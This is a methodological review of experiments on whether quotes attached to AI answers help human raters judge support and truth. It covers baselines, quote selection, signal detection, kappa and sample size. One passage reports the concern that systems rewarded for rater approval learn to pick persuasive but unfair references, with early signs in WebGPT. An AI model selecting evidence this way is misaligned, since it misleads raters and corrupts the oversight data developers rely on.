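# Do attached quotations make human raters more accurate or faster? The experimental evidence

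## What an attached quote is and what can be measured about it

An attached quote is a verbatim excerpt from a source, placed beside an AI-generated statement that a person has to judge. That person is called a rater, or a "judge" in some studies. Raters may be crowd workers paid by the hour, trained fact-checkers, or product users who want to check an answer before acting on it.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study of fact-checking, gives a representative example of the help its raters could get. The sentence under review claims that strawberries are a source of vitamin C and that the amount is a significant part of the recommended daily value. Three numbered quotes accompany it. An article on berries puts the vitamin C in fresh strawberries at 5 to 50 mg per 100 grams, a page on vitamins gives an adult's daily need as 40 mg, and a US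 Department of Agriculture food table lists 58.8 mg per 100 grams. A rater might have a minute to mark the sentence accurate, inaccurate, unsupported or disputed. According to the government table, 100 grams of strawberries provide almost one and a half times the daily need, but at the low end of the berry article's range they provide only an eighth of it. A rater who reads only one of those two quotes may form quite a different impression from a rater who reads both.

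### Why developers attach quotes

Developers use human ratings to train and test AI systems. In the usual training method, raters compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer raters will prefer. They then tune the system towards answers that the reward model scores highly. In testing, developers use ratings to measure how often a finished system gets its facts right. Raters' mistakes end up in the data in both cases, and Jain and colleagues warn that unreliable feedback may reward answers that only look good.

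Raters make such mistakes partly because claims can be technical or vague, and raters who search the web may still lack the expertise to judge what they find. Two early question-answering systems therefore gave raters passages copied from web pages along with each answer. These were OpenAI's WebGPT (Nakano, Hilton et al., 2021) and DeepMind's GopherCite, described in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz et al., 2022).

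Menick and colleagues preferred quotes to links as evidence because a rater can appraise a short excerpt faster and more specifically than a whole web page. Quoting is still less common than citing. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveyed 134 papers on systems that generate text with evidence and found that 75% dealt with citing sources and 13% with quoting them.

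A person or a program has to pick the excerpt. In GopherCite, the model that writes the answer also picks the quote. Jain and colleagues built a separate fact-checking model that searches the web and selects passages. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Australian research agency CSIRO, used a standard search formula that ranks an article's paragraphs by the words they share with the AI's answer. Software can guarantee that a quote's wording is genuine, and GopherCite does so by restricting the model, once it starts quoting, to text that occurs in the source. There is no comparable guarantee that the quote is well chosen. Jain and colleagues warn raters in their interface that the quoted text certainly comes from the web page but may still be untrustworthy, insufficient or irrelevant.

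### Whether the source supports a claim, and whether the claim is true

A rater who looks at a claim and a quote may have to judge either whether the given source backs the claim (a support judgment) or whether the claim is correct (a truth judgment).

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines a formal test for whether a passage supports a statement. A statement *s* is attributable to a passage *P* if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to *P*, *s*". In their example, the statement is that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. The passage gives his birth date as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968, so the statement passes, although the hearer has to do the subtraction. The test deliberately does not assess whether the passage is correct,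 because Rashkin and colleagues treat source quality as something to measure separately.

The two judgments can differ, because a quote can support a false claim or fail to support a true one. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted an encyclopedia passage on the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses that contain controversial books, it answered that they burn them and quoted a passage about the plot of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Raters marked both answers as supported, but both are false in the real world. If the birth date were deleted from the Harrison passage, the claim about his age would still be true, but the passage would no longer support it.

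Studies do not always separate judgments of support from judgments of truth, and the label on a rating scale does not reliably show which one raters made. GopherCite's instructions defined "supported" as evidence sufficient to convince the rater that the whole answer is true. They also told raters to withhold the label if they happened to know that the answer was false, so the rating combined both judgments. The raters who passed the Red Bull answer seem, from their comments, to have known that it was not literally true, but passed it anyway. Irons and colleagues asked participants to mark answers "correct" or "incorrect", but "correct" meant faithful to one particular article, so an error in the article would not have counted against the AI. Jain and colleagues asked raters to judge whether claims were true, and allowed them to research the claims online. *ExpertQA* (2023), a collection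 of expert-written questions with AI answers, treats attribution and factuality as separate properties of each claim.

Quotes can help raters judge whether a source supports a claim without helping them judge whether the claim is true. If the quote is the source in question, the rater has everything needed to judge support. Judging truth also depends on whether the source is reliable and what other sources contain, and the quote may not provide information about either.

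### Four outcomes

Experiments on raters measure some or all of four things.

Accuracy is the share of a rater's judgments that match a reference label, which is the answer the researchers treat as correct. Jain and colleagues used the majority verdict of three raters with special training in fact-checking as the reference label. Irons and colleagues planted errors by having a model write plausible wrong answers, so they knew which answers were wrong.

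Time per judgment is how long a rater takes over one item, or, turned round, how many items a rater completes in an hour.

Agreement is how often different raters give the same judgment on the same item. Researchers often correct it for chance with a statistic such as kappa. It doesn't use a reference label, so it is easy to compute but cannot show whether the raters are right.

Confidence is how sure raters say they are, usually on a short scale. In the DeepMind study, the scale had four points, from "not at all confident" to "completely confident".

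An invented example shows how loosely these four are related. Three raters each judge the same ten AI answers, of which seven are right and three are wrong. Without quotes, each rater wrongly rejects two right answers and wrongly accepts one wrong one, and no two raters misjudge the same answer. With quotes, all three raters accept all ten answers.

| | Without quotes | With quotes |
|---|---|---|
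| Accuracy of each rater | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Time per judgment | 2 minutes | 1 minute |
| Agreement between any two raters | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Confidence, on a scale of 1 to 4 | 2 | 4 |
| AI answers accepted | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Right answers accepted | 5 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

These quotes have made no rater more accurate, though a manager who tracked only speed, agreement and confidence would call them a success. The data may even have got worse if the project, like many, collects several ratings per item and keeps the majority verdict. Without quotes, when one rater makes a mistake, the other two outvote it, so the majority is right on all ten items. With quotes, the raters make the same mistakes, and the majority is right on only seven.

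The opposite is just as conceivable. A rater who sees the conflicting strawberry figures might become less confident, take longer, and judge more accurately as a result.

### Acceptance, over-reliance and under-reliance

The acceptance rate is the share of AI answers that a rater marks as correct. The ideal rate depends on how many answers are correct, so a high or low rate is not good or bad in itself. In the invented case, the ideal rate was seven in ten, but a rater could also reach it by accepting some wrong answers and rejecting some right ones. A developer wants discrimination, which is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, regardless of how readily the rater accepts answers in general.

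*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI output or inappropriately handing a decision to an AI. It traces the idea to Parasuraman and Riley, who contrasted the misuse of automation with its disuse in 1997. Over-reliance in this sense is a behavior, whereas trust is an attitude that researchers usually measure by questionnaire. People may also rely on a system to save time, so reliance and trust need not rise and fall together. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) accordingly records both how often participants used an AI's predictions and how much they felt they relied on it.

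That definition is a little too broad for an experiment on quotes. Each rater in the invented case accepts one wrong answer even without quotes, so the quotes didn't cause that error. Jain and colleagues therefore compare raters with and without help, and define over-reliance as doing worse with help on the items where the AI is wrong. In the table, over-reliance is the drop from two wrong answers rejected without quotes to none rejected with them.

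Under-reliance is the opposite failure, in which the rater judges wrongly even though the AI's help was right. Jain and colleagues measure it as the error rate on items where the assistant had the right verdict. Because they subtract nothing from this rate and few raters are perfect on any set of items, some under-reliance will almost always remain, whereas over-reliance can be zero or even negative.

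The studies also differ in what "the AI is wrong" refers to. Irons and colleagues mean that the answer under review is wrong, so over-reliance means letting an error through. Jain and colleagues mean that the fact-checking assistant's verdict on the answer is wrong. That verdict can reject a true sentence, and a rater who follows it over-relies by rejecting the sentence too. But raters who saw only the quotes never saw the verdict, and the quotes may have been sound even where the verdict was not. Jain and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their measure.

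### What quotes might do to a rater

The argument for attaching quotes is that they make claims faster to check. Without a quote, a rater with a fixed amount of time has to find a source, locate the relevant lines and compare them with the claim. An attached quote removes most of the searching, so the rater mainly has to compare. Nakano and colleagues add that deciding whether sources support a claim is much easier than deciding whether an arbitrary claim is true. They also say that it is easier to write unambiguous instructions for judging support, which should make raters agree more often. Quotes should help most visibly when the AI is wrong. If the answer places a study in Canada and the quoted line places it in Scotland, a rater who would never have opened the article can catch the error.

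This reasoning holds only if the excerpt contains what matters, the source is sound, and the rater reads the excerpt. Some claims are also hard to support with a quote. Menick and colleagues give the example "No US President was ever an AI researcher", which no single passage is likely to establish, although a list of every president's occupation would.

The opposing expectation is that a quote makes an answer more believable whether or not the answer is correct. Nakano and colleagues raised this concern about their own system, because its answers looked more authoritative partly due to their citations and people already tend to defer to automated systems. Ibrahim and colleagues list citations among the features that make language models resemble experts and so seem more authoritative. On this view, a hurried rater may accept a claim because it has a quote attached and barely compare the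 two.

Selective quotation can mislead even careful readers. Menick and colleagues point out that a quote from one study can seem convincing to a rater who does not know that several other studies failed to replicate it. Training can make this worse, because rewarding a system when raters approve of its answers gives it an incentive to pick references they find persuasive, whether or not those references are fair. Nakano and colleagues saw early signs of this in WebGPT and expected it to get worse with more capable models.

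Both expectations can hold at once, for different raters or different items. They are hard to distinguish on correct answers, because raters will accept the answer, and so appear more accurate, whether the quote makes a true claim easier to verify or merely makes it look respectable. On wrong answers, easier checking should lead to more rejections and borrowed credibility to fewer. An experiment whose items are nearly all correct therefore has little power to distinguish the two expectations, however many raters it recruits.

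## Setting up a fair test of whether quotes help

Design choices such as the share of wrong answers can determine an experiment's result before any rater starts work. The most important choice is probably the baseline, the condition the experimenter compares quotes against.

### The baseline

Raters in the baseline group may work from memory, with a search engine, or with the whole document behind the answer. Raters working from memory must guess at whatever they don't know, so almost any relevant text will look useful by comparison. That baseline shows whether a quote contains usable information, but few projects would ask raters to work that way. Open web search is a fairer baseline where raters normally research claims themselves, as in the ten-condition fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues. The whole document is fairer where everyone knows which source matters. It is also hard to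 beat on accuracy, because it contains every quote that could be taken from it.

Quotes can appear to help or hurt depending on the baseline. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, raters were right 85.7% of the time with the whole article, 83.1% with three retrieved paragraphs, and 80.8% with an explanation written by a language model. Accuracy with the paragraphs was therefore 2.6 points lower than with the article and 2.3 points higher than with the explanation, but the three groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.08), so both differences are uncertain. Raters took 33.0 seconds per judgment with the paragraphs, 45.8 with the article, and 25.4 with the explanation. A team that now links to the full article could conclude that the paragraphs make raters faster but less accurate, while a team that now shows AI explanations could conclude the opposite.

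The choice of baseline can also determine whether a gain is statistically significant. In the study by Jain and colleagues, raters who saw quotes always saw the assistant's search results as well, and they scored 73.3%. That was significantly better than the 67.3% scored by unaided raters, but not significantly better than the 68.7% scored by raters who saw the search results without the selected quotes. The second comparison isolates the effect of the quotes because both groups saw the search results.

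Both groups should also work during the same period. Unaided raters in that study reached 74.1% in a later wave, after more practice. If the researchers had compared the earlier quote group with this later baseline, a gain of 6 points would have looked like a loss of almost 1. They avoided this by running a new baseline in each wave.

### Who picks the quotes, and whether raters can open the source

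The result of an experiment on quotes depends partly on who selected them. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 freelance writers to argue for one of two answers to a question about a long story, and to pick supporting quotes of up to 250 characters. When a judge chose the answer a writer had argued for, the writer earned 10 cents if it was right and 50 cents if it was wrong. Writers who picked quotes for wrong answers were thus paid to mislead. This design suits a team worried that a system might pick flattering evidence for its own mistakes.

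Automatic selection is closer to what most products would do, but it can unintentionally have the same bias. In the study by Irons and colleagues, for example, when an answer was wrong, the selector still retrieved the paragraphs that most resembled it. A more neutral selector looks for evidence on both sides, as Jain and colleagues trained their model to do. Good results with one selector may not carry over to another.

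Right and wrong answers need to have the same number of quotes, because if right answers have more, raters can score well just by choosing the answer with more quotes. Parrish and colleagues found that when judges saw quotes without arguments, each additional quote for an answer raised the rate at which they chose it by 2.8 percentage points.

Experimenters also have to decide whether raters can see the full source. Irons and colleagues withheld the article from the group given paragraphs. This isolates the effect of the excerpt, but raters can't find the relevant line if the excerpt omits it. Parrish and colleagues let judges click on a quote to see it highlighted in the story. This is closer to a real product, but the quote then also helps judges find the passage in the story, so experimenters should record how often judges click on quotes.

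### Time limits, pay and attention checks

Without a time limit, raters can use the help from quotes to answer more accurately or to finish sooner, so the experimenter must report both accuracy and time. A limit makes any benefit show up mainly as accuracy, but it can also exaggerate it. Parrish and colleagues set a limit of 90 seconds, which is enough time to read a few quotes but not a 5,000-word story. In their pilots with limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds, extra time made little difference, though judges without quotes gained the most from it. The fairest limit is the time raters will have in the real job.

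Pay affects how hard raters work without help. A flat fee per item rewards haste, and an hourly wage doesn't reward either speed or care. Parrish and colleagues paid 15 cents per item plus 40 cents for each correct answer, hoping to discourage guessing. The bonus alone would not have stopped it, because a judge who is right 65% of the time earns an average of 41 cents per item, while one who picks at random between the two options earns 35 cents in a fraction of the time.

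Jain and colleagues tested a bonus worth an hour's pay for raters who reached 80% accuracy. Quotes raised accuracy by 3.5 points with the bonus (from 68.9% to 72.4%) and by 6 points without it, but only the 6-point gain was statistically significant. Chance could easily produce the difference between the two gains, so the result doesn't establish that quotes mostly make up for low effort.

Attention checks catch workers who guess despite the pay. Parrish and colleagues made about one item in ten an easy check, for example by attaching unrelated quotes to the wrong answer. They barred the 6.2% of workers who had seen at least five checks and got fewer than 60% right.

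Exclusion rules can bias the comparison if they differ between groups. Irons and colleagues kept a rater's work on an article if the rater had opened the full text at least once, but raters given quoted paragraphs had to open them for at least four of the five answers. The difference is practical, since one article serves all five answers, but the second rule keeps only people who opened nearly every quote. The result therefore applies only to quotes that raters open. If a team just displays quotes, some raters will probably ignore them.

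### Which answers, and which raters

A random sample of a product's answers has a realistic share of errors, but perhaps too few to study. Irons and colleagues made 30% of answers wrong, and Parrish and colleagues gave judges one right and one wrong option every time. Adding wrong answers is legitimate if the experimenter reports results for right and wrong answers separately, so that readers can recalculate overall accuracy for a different share of errors. However, raters may become more suspicious when they see more errors than usual, and recalculating accuracy doesn't correct for that.

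*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) divides labeling error into the item's difficulty, the rater's stable tendencies, and temporary circumstances such as fatigue. Using the same items in every condition removes differences in difficulty from the comparison. Using the same raters throughout also removes differences in their stable tendencies, so Parrish and colleagues rotated judges through all conditions in random order and never showed anyone the same question twice. Judges who did well without quotes also tended to do well with them (r = 0.3).

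The drawback of rotation is that raters learn. Judges in that study improved by about 4 points between their first ten and last ten tasks in each condition, and habits learned with quotes may persist after the quotes are removed. Using separate groups avoids this but requires many more raters, because one group may happen to contain better ones.

### Reference labels and their errors

Reference labels may come from trained labelers, the answer key of a reading test, or researchers who plant errors. Planted errors give the most certain labels, but they may be easier or harder to spot than the mistakes AI systems make. Even with planted errors, someone has to check the labels, as one author did in the study by Irons and colleagues.

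Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, looked for labeling errors in 1,749 items from 14 collections that test whether a document supports a statement. They had AI models flag suspicious labels and then inspected 344 items by hand. They judged 117 items (6.7%) mislabeled and another 159 (9.1%) ambiguous. These figures are probably too low, because nobody inspected the items where the models agreed with the existing label. Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous items moved one specialized fact-checking model from second to fifth out of nine.

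If label errors are unrelated to the raters' own errors, they shrink any gain. Let *a* be a rater's true accuracy and *e* the share of wrong labels. A rater matches the label when both are right or both are wrong, so with two possible verdicts:

measured accuracy = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

With 6.7% of labels wrong, a perfect rater scores only 93.3%. A true rise in accuracy from 67% to 73% is measured as a rise from 64.7% to 69.9%, which is 5.2 points instead of 6.

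Related errors are more dangerous because they can make quotes seem to help when they don't. Suppose a popular web page is wrong, the labelers trusted it, and the attached quote comes from it. Raters who follow the quote will be wrong but will match the label. Conversely, a rater who finds a decisive second source that the labelers didn't see can be right but marked wrong. *Verify with Caution* (2025) cites unequal access to information as a major source of disagreement between human labels and automated checkers. Labelers should therefore have more time and material than the raters, and should not see the quotes under test.

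A majority vote among labelers, like one among raters, corrects independent mistakes but not shared ones. If three labelers are each right 90% of the time and make mistakes independently, their majority vote is right about 97% of the time.

### Separating discrimination from a leaning to accept

Signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, puts separate numbers on discrimination and on the general leaning to accept or reject.

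Imagine that each answer gives the rater some impression of credibility. Right answers look more credible on average, but the two kinds overlap, and the rater accepts everything above some line. The distance between the two averages is the rater's discrimination, written *d′* ("d-prime"). The position of the line is the criterion, *c*. Using the formulas in Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, with "accept" as the positive response:

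*d′* = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

*c* = −½ × [z(share of right answers accepted) + z(share of wrong answers accepted)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A *d′* of 0 means the rater cannot tell right from wrong. A rater with a negative *c* leans toward accepting, and one with a positive *c* leans toward rejecting. Some papers treat rejection as the positive response, which reverses the sign of *c*. Shares of exactly 0% or 100% have no finite z, so researchers adjust them slightly before converting them.

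In the following invented case, raters judge 250 answers, of which 175 are right and 75 wrong.

| | Without quotes | With quotes |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 147 of 175 (84%) | 168 of 175 (96%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 36 of 75 (48%) | 57 of 75 (76%) |
| Accuracy | 186 of 250 (74.4%) | 186 of 250 (74.4%) |
| Acceptance rate | 73.2% | 90.0% |
| *d′* | 0.99 − (−0.05) = 1.04 | 1.75 − 0.71 = 1.04 |
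| *c* | −0.47 | −1.23 |

With quotes, raters are more willing to accept any answer but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They accept 21 more right answers and 21 more wrong ones. The same behavior would have raised accuracy from 80.8% to 88.8% if only 10% of the answers had been wrong, and lowered it from 68% to 60% if half had been wrong. An experimenter who reports only accuracy can therefore get a gain, a loss or no effect by changing the share of wrong answers.

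If exactly 30% of answers were wrong, the averages published by Irons and colleagues imply a *d′* of about 2.0 with the whole article, 1.9 with paragraphs and 1.8 with AI explanations. The criterion varies much more, at about −0.4 with the article, −0.1 with paragraphs and −1.2 with explanations. These values are rough because they come from group averages. Benk and Miller found a similar pattern among 290 people who judged whether a theme was present in a set of words. Accuracy and *d′* did not differ significantly between conditions, but people who saw an AI recommendation accepted themes on less evidence.

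Extra material can also lead a judge to reject more correct answers. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave language models acting as judges increasingly detailed accounts of how an answer had supposedly been checked. The models still caught nearly all errors, but the share of correct answers rejected by the most susceptible model rose from 58% to 96%. Human raters may well react differently.

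According to the model in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), shifting the criterion toward acceptance helps when the AI is more accurate than the person, while a neutral criterion works best when the two are about equally accurate. But a team can get the benefit of that shift by telling raters how often the AI is right, without paying anyone to select quotes.

### How many judgments, and how many raters

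Suppose quotes raise accuracy from 67% to 73%, roughly the gain that Jain and colleagues measured. Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning that four out of five such experiments would detect a real gain of that size at the 5% significance level. For two separate groups with accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of independent judgments needed in each is approximately:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

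Detecting a 6-point difference would take 7.85 × (0.221 + 0.197) ÷ 0.0036, or about 910, independent judgments per group. Label errors at the rate that Seo and colleagues found would raise this to nearly 1,300. Smaller differences require far more judgments. Detecting the 2.6-point difference between paragraphs and the whole article would take about 3,000 per group. Irons and colleagues had 810 (54 people with 15 judgments each), so they could have missed a real loss of a few points when they described the two as comparable.

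Judgments by the same rater are also correlated, because a careful person is careful on many items. Ignoring this makes confidence intervals too narrow and p-values too small, as *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* explains for patients who share a clinic. The standard correction multiplies the required number of judgments by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of judgments per rater and ρ is the correlation between judgments by the same rater. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most such correlations between 0 and 0.20. That range does not come from AI raters, so the values below are assumptions.

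| Assumed ρ | Raters per group at 15 judgments each | At 36 each | At 200 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61 | 26 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 104 | 70 | 50 |
| 0.10 | 146 | 114 | 96 |
| 0.20 | 232 | 203 | 187 |

Five raters per group, each judging 200 items, would be enough if every judgment were independent, but they are too few if ρ is even 0.05. Their 1,000 judgments then carry about as much information as 91 independent ones. Adding items barely helps, because the equivalent number of independent judgments can never exceed 5 ÷ 0.05, or 100. With 100 independent judgments per group, the smallest difference an experiment can reliably detect is about 18 points, three times the gain in question.

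Having the same five people work with and without quotes makes the comparison more precise, but five people are still too few to distinguish a 6-point gain in accuracy from no gain. If each person makes 50 judgments in each condition, chance alone gives an individual's measured gain a standard deviation of about 9 points. The 95% confidence interval for the average of five people then extends about 11 points either way, even if quotes help all of them equally. A five-person comparison of quote formats can still show that a layout confuses people.

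A fair test also needs varied items. The 15 fields that Irons and colleagues tested came from three articles about threatened animals, so adding more raters would not show whether the result holds for contracts or medical records.

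## Judging whether a source supports a claim

Judging whether a source supports a statement takes the least outside knowledge of any judgment raters make, because they need to consider only the statement and the source, which are both on the screen. Rashkin and colleagues turned their "according to the source" test into a two-question rating procedure, and several later studies build on it.

### Two questions in a fixed order

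The rater first sees the AI's statement and any earlier turns of the conversation, with the source hidden, and judges whether all of the information in the statement is understandable. The rater can use the earlier turns to interpret the statement, so "NBC" is clear as a reply to a user who asks which network broadcasts the soap opera *Days of Our Lives*. If a user asks how many championships Michael Jordan won, the reply "it is the best team in the NBA" fails because the rater can't tell what "it" refers to. A news summary that gives "the magnitude" without mentioning an earthquake fails for the same reason.

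Hiding the source at first keeps raters strict about what the statement itself says. Because people try to make sense of what they read, raters who can see the source may use it to fill gaps in the statement, and so judge a clearer statement than the one the system wrote. An interface that shows the statement and the quote together from the start lacks this safeguard.

If the statement is understandable, the interface reveals the source, and the rater decides whether it supports all of the information in the statement. To do this, the rater first works out what the statement claims, using the conversation but ignoring the source, then puts "according to the document" in front of the claim and decides whether the result is accurate. One unsupported detail is enough for a "no". For example, if the document says only that the New York subway opened in 1904, a statement that it opened in late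 1904 fails. A statement also fails if its wording is misleading or it leaves out important context. Raters ignore relevance, so a reply that doesn't answer the user's question can still pass.

Raters can also flag an item and skip it, for example because the text is garbled, the source requires expert knowledge, or the source gives too little context to identify its subject. In one example, the claim is about where the Hero golf challenge will be held, and the source is a single sentence about where "the event" will take place from 2015, without the event's name. Attached quotes are especially prone to this problem because a few sentences taken from a page often leave out the name of their subject.

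Five raters judged each item, and the majority verdict was used. The support score covers only understandable statements, so readers also need to know what share of statements were understandable. One small model without task-specific training produced understandable answers 43% of the time, and raters found 82.6% of those supported, so about 36% of all its answers passed both steps.

### How researchers prepare the raters

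Rashkin and colleagues employed nine full-time raters in Hyderabad, India, none of whom had a background in linguistics. In a pilot of 50 to 100 items, the raters wrote out a reason for every rating. The researchers read these reasons, looked for common errors, and revised the instructions to address them. They later inspected part of the main ratings, decided borderline cases the raters had collected, and added recurring ones to the guidelines.

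A project lead on the rating team also audited samples of the work. The lead scored the quality of the first batch of summary ratings at 67%, based on only about half a dozen judgments, and the fourth and later batches at 100%. Overall quality was lowest for descriptions of tables, at 96%. The lead checked about a quarter of the judgments for that task but only 4% to 7% for the others, so more thorough audits might have lowered the other scores too.

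Crowd workers can do the task if researchers select them carefully. For *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), Liu, Zhang and Liang recruited 34 raters through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Candidates read the guidelines and rated five practice responses. The researchers reviewed each person's work, sent individual feedback, and admitted only those who did well to the main study. All the agreement figures below come from raters who had some similar preparation, and untrained users would probably be less consistent.

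### Partial support

Many AI-written sentences contain several facts, and a source often supports only some of them. The procedure from Hyderabad labels a partly supported sentence "not fully attributable", the same label it gives a wholly invented one. This keeps the choice simple for the rater but doesn't record whether the source supports any of the sentence.

Liu and colleagues audited four search engines that write answers with citations, and had raters judge whether each citation gave full, partial or no support to its sentence. They kept the middle level because two citations can each support a different part of a sentence. If a sentence lists two health benefits of cycling and each citation supports one of them, both citations are useful although neither is sufficient. Raters therefore also judged whether the citations together supported the whole sentence. Liu and colleagues gave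 credit for a partly supporting citation only if the citations together supported the whole sentence and no single citation did so alone.

*Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses four categories, because a source that doesn't support a claim may contradict it or be irrelevant to it. In its example of partial support, the claim is that Heath Ledger plays Patrick in the film *10 Things I Hate About You*, and the cited passage lists Ledger among the film's stars but doesn't mention his role.

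Two teams with identical judgments can report considerably different results, depending on how they count partial support. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) collected 6,742 judgments from raters who worked without machine help. These raters found full support in 40.8% of cases, partial support in 24.5% and no support in 34.7%. The share of supported sentences is therefore 41% if only full support counts, 65% if any support counts, and 53% if partial support gets half credit, which is the weighting Thakur and colleagues chose.

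Partial support also causes the most disagreement among raters. To recognize it, a rater has to split the sentence into separate facts and look for each one in the source. Hu and colleagues found that their raters often confused partial support with irrelevance and sometimes relied on shared keywords when they didn't know the subject well. In the Ledger example, a rater who sees the film and the actor in both texts could easily mark full support. Raters also had trouble with contradiction, because noticing that two facts can't both be true may require knowledge that neither text contains.

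### What 82% agreement means

To measure consistency, Liu and colleagues had three people rate each of 250 responses. Pairs of raters agreed 82.0% of the time on whether a citation supported its statement, and 82.2% of the time on whether several citations together did. The researchers call this high agreement, but two raters who mark almost everything as supported will agree often even if they never read the sources.

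Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, with the agreement *p*ₑ that two raters would reach by chance if each kept the same overall mix of labels but assigned them at random:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means as much agreement as expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that. Suppose two raters judge 100 statements from a mediocre system and 100 from a good one.

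| | Mediocre system | Good system |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters choose "supported" | 41 | 81 |
| Both choose "unsupported" | 41 | 1 |
| Only the first chooses "supported" | 9 | 9 |
| Only the second chooses "supported" | 9 | 9 |
| Observed agreement | 82% | 82% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.64 | 0 |

For the mediocre system, each rater chooses "supported" half the time. Chance agreement is therefore 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50%, and kappa is (0.82 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50 = 0.64. For the good system, each rater chooses "supported" 90 times in 100, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. This equals their actual agreement, so kappa is 0. Each rater marked ten statements as unsupported, but they had only one in common, as expected from random picking. These raters are therefore useless for catching the few bad citations of a good system, even though they agree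 82% of the time.

Liu and colleagues don't report kappa, but we can estimate it roughly. Across the whole audit, 74.5% of citations supported their statements. If the raters had made yes-or-no judgments with that split, chance agreement would be 62% and kappa about 0.53. The raters also had a middle level, so the true value could be somewhat different, but it is probably well above zero and well below what most readers would infer from 82% agreement.

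Hu and colleagues do report kappa, using Fleiss's version for more than two raters. Three raters reached 0.780 on 398 items whose evidence a program had generated from a database of facts, and 0.748 on 276 items with answers and citations from AI systems. Given the mix of categories in the published version of the second set, a kappa of 0.748 corresponds to about 83% agreement, almost the same as in the search-engine audit. Kappa is higher than in the audit because the items are spread more evenly across four categories, so raters are less likely to agree by chance.

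These raters also had advantages that few projects can offer. They had written the paper, so they knew the categories well, and they had discarded 26 items that more than one of them found unclear. Their final labels cover only the items on which all three agreed. This makes the labels more reliable but removes many borderline cases that ordinary raters would struggle with, so anyone tested against those labels will score higher than they would in daily work.

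Percentage agreement can be misleading, as data from Rashkin and colleagues show. On replies about Wikipedia topics, pairs of raters agreed 93% of the time on whether a reply was understandable and 88% of the time on whether the source supported it. But Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and can be read much like kappa, was lower for understandability (0.60) than for support (0.79). Raters had little opportunity to disagree about understandability because almost all the replies in four of the five sets were understandable. The share of supported replies ranged from 16% to 92% across the sets, so 88% agreement was harder to reach by chance.

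The number of labels also affects agreement. Thakur and colleagues' raters and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, chose the same label on the three-level scale in 56% of cases, and the published counts give a kappa of about 0.33. Merging partial support with no support, as the strict rule does, would raise agreement on the same judgments to 74% and kappa to about 0.47. In at least three quarters of the mismatches, either the raters or GPT-4o had chosen "partial support".

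### What the judgments cost

In *HAGRID*, Kamalloo, Jafari and colleagues (2023) had four specialist raters judge AI answers that cited Wikipedia passages. The raters decided whether each answer was informative, meaning that it usefully answered the question, and whether the cited passages supported it. Judging support took three to five times as long as judging informativeness, because raters had to read every cited passage carefully. The researchers report this ratio as an observation and publish no timings. Because of the extra time, they could afford support labels for only 754 of the 3,214 answers in the training set, even with about 1,400 hours of paid work. Every answer was labeled for informativeness.

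Rashkin and colleagues report that at the start of regular work, a rater needed 137 seconds for a conversational reply, 238 for a description of a table and 308 for a news summary. By the end of the project, an experienced rater needed an average of 73, 194 and 264 seconds. With five raters per item, a finished label then took about 6 minutes of work for a reply and 22 for a summary. Liu and colleagues paid raters a dollar per response, which might contain several citations, and report that each response took about four minutes. In that time, raters also scored the response's fluency and usefulness and copied out the sentences that supported each statement.

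None of these studies measures what an attached quote adds. Raters can't judge support without a source, so the natural test would compare a short quote with the full document, using the same statements for both. None of the researchers did this. Their figures measure how consistently and quickly trained people do the task once they have a source.

In the Hyderabad data, alpha for support was 0.79 where the source was a single sentence, 0.76 where it was a passage from a document, and 0.69 where it was a whole news article. The news task was also the slowest. These results hint that shorter sources make support easier to judge. But the news summaries were also longer than the conversational replies and contained more facts to check, so source length may not explain the difference.

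### From agreement to error

Raters who agree with one another may all be making the same mistake or being too lenient. To check for this, two of the researchers behind the Hyderabad study rated 50 conversational replies and 50 news summaries themselves and settled on a joint answer for each. On whether the source supported a reply, two ordinary raters agreed with each other 89% of the time (alpha 0.76), but a rater agreed with the researchers only 78% of the time (alpha 0.54). For summaries, the drop was smaller, from 89% to 86%.

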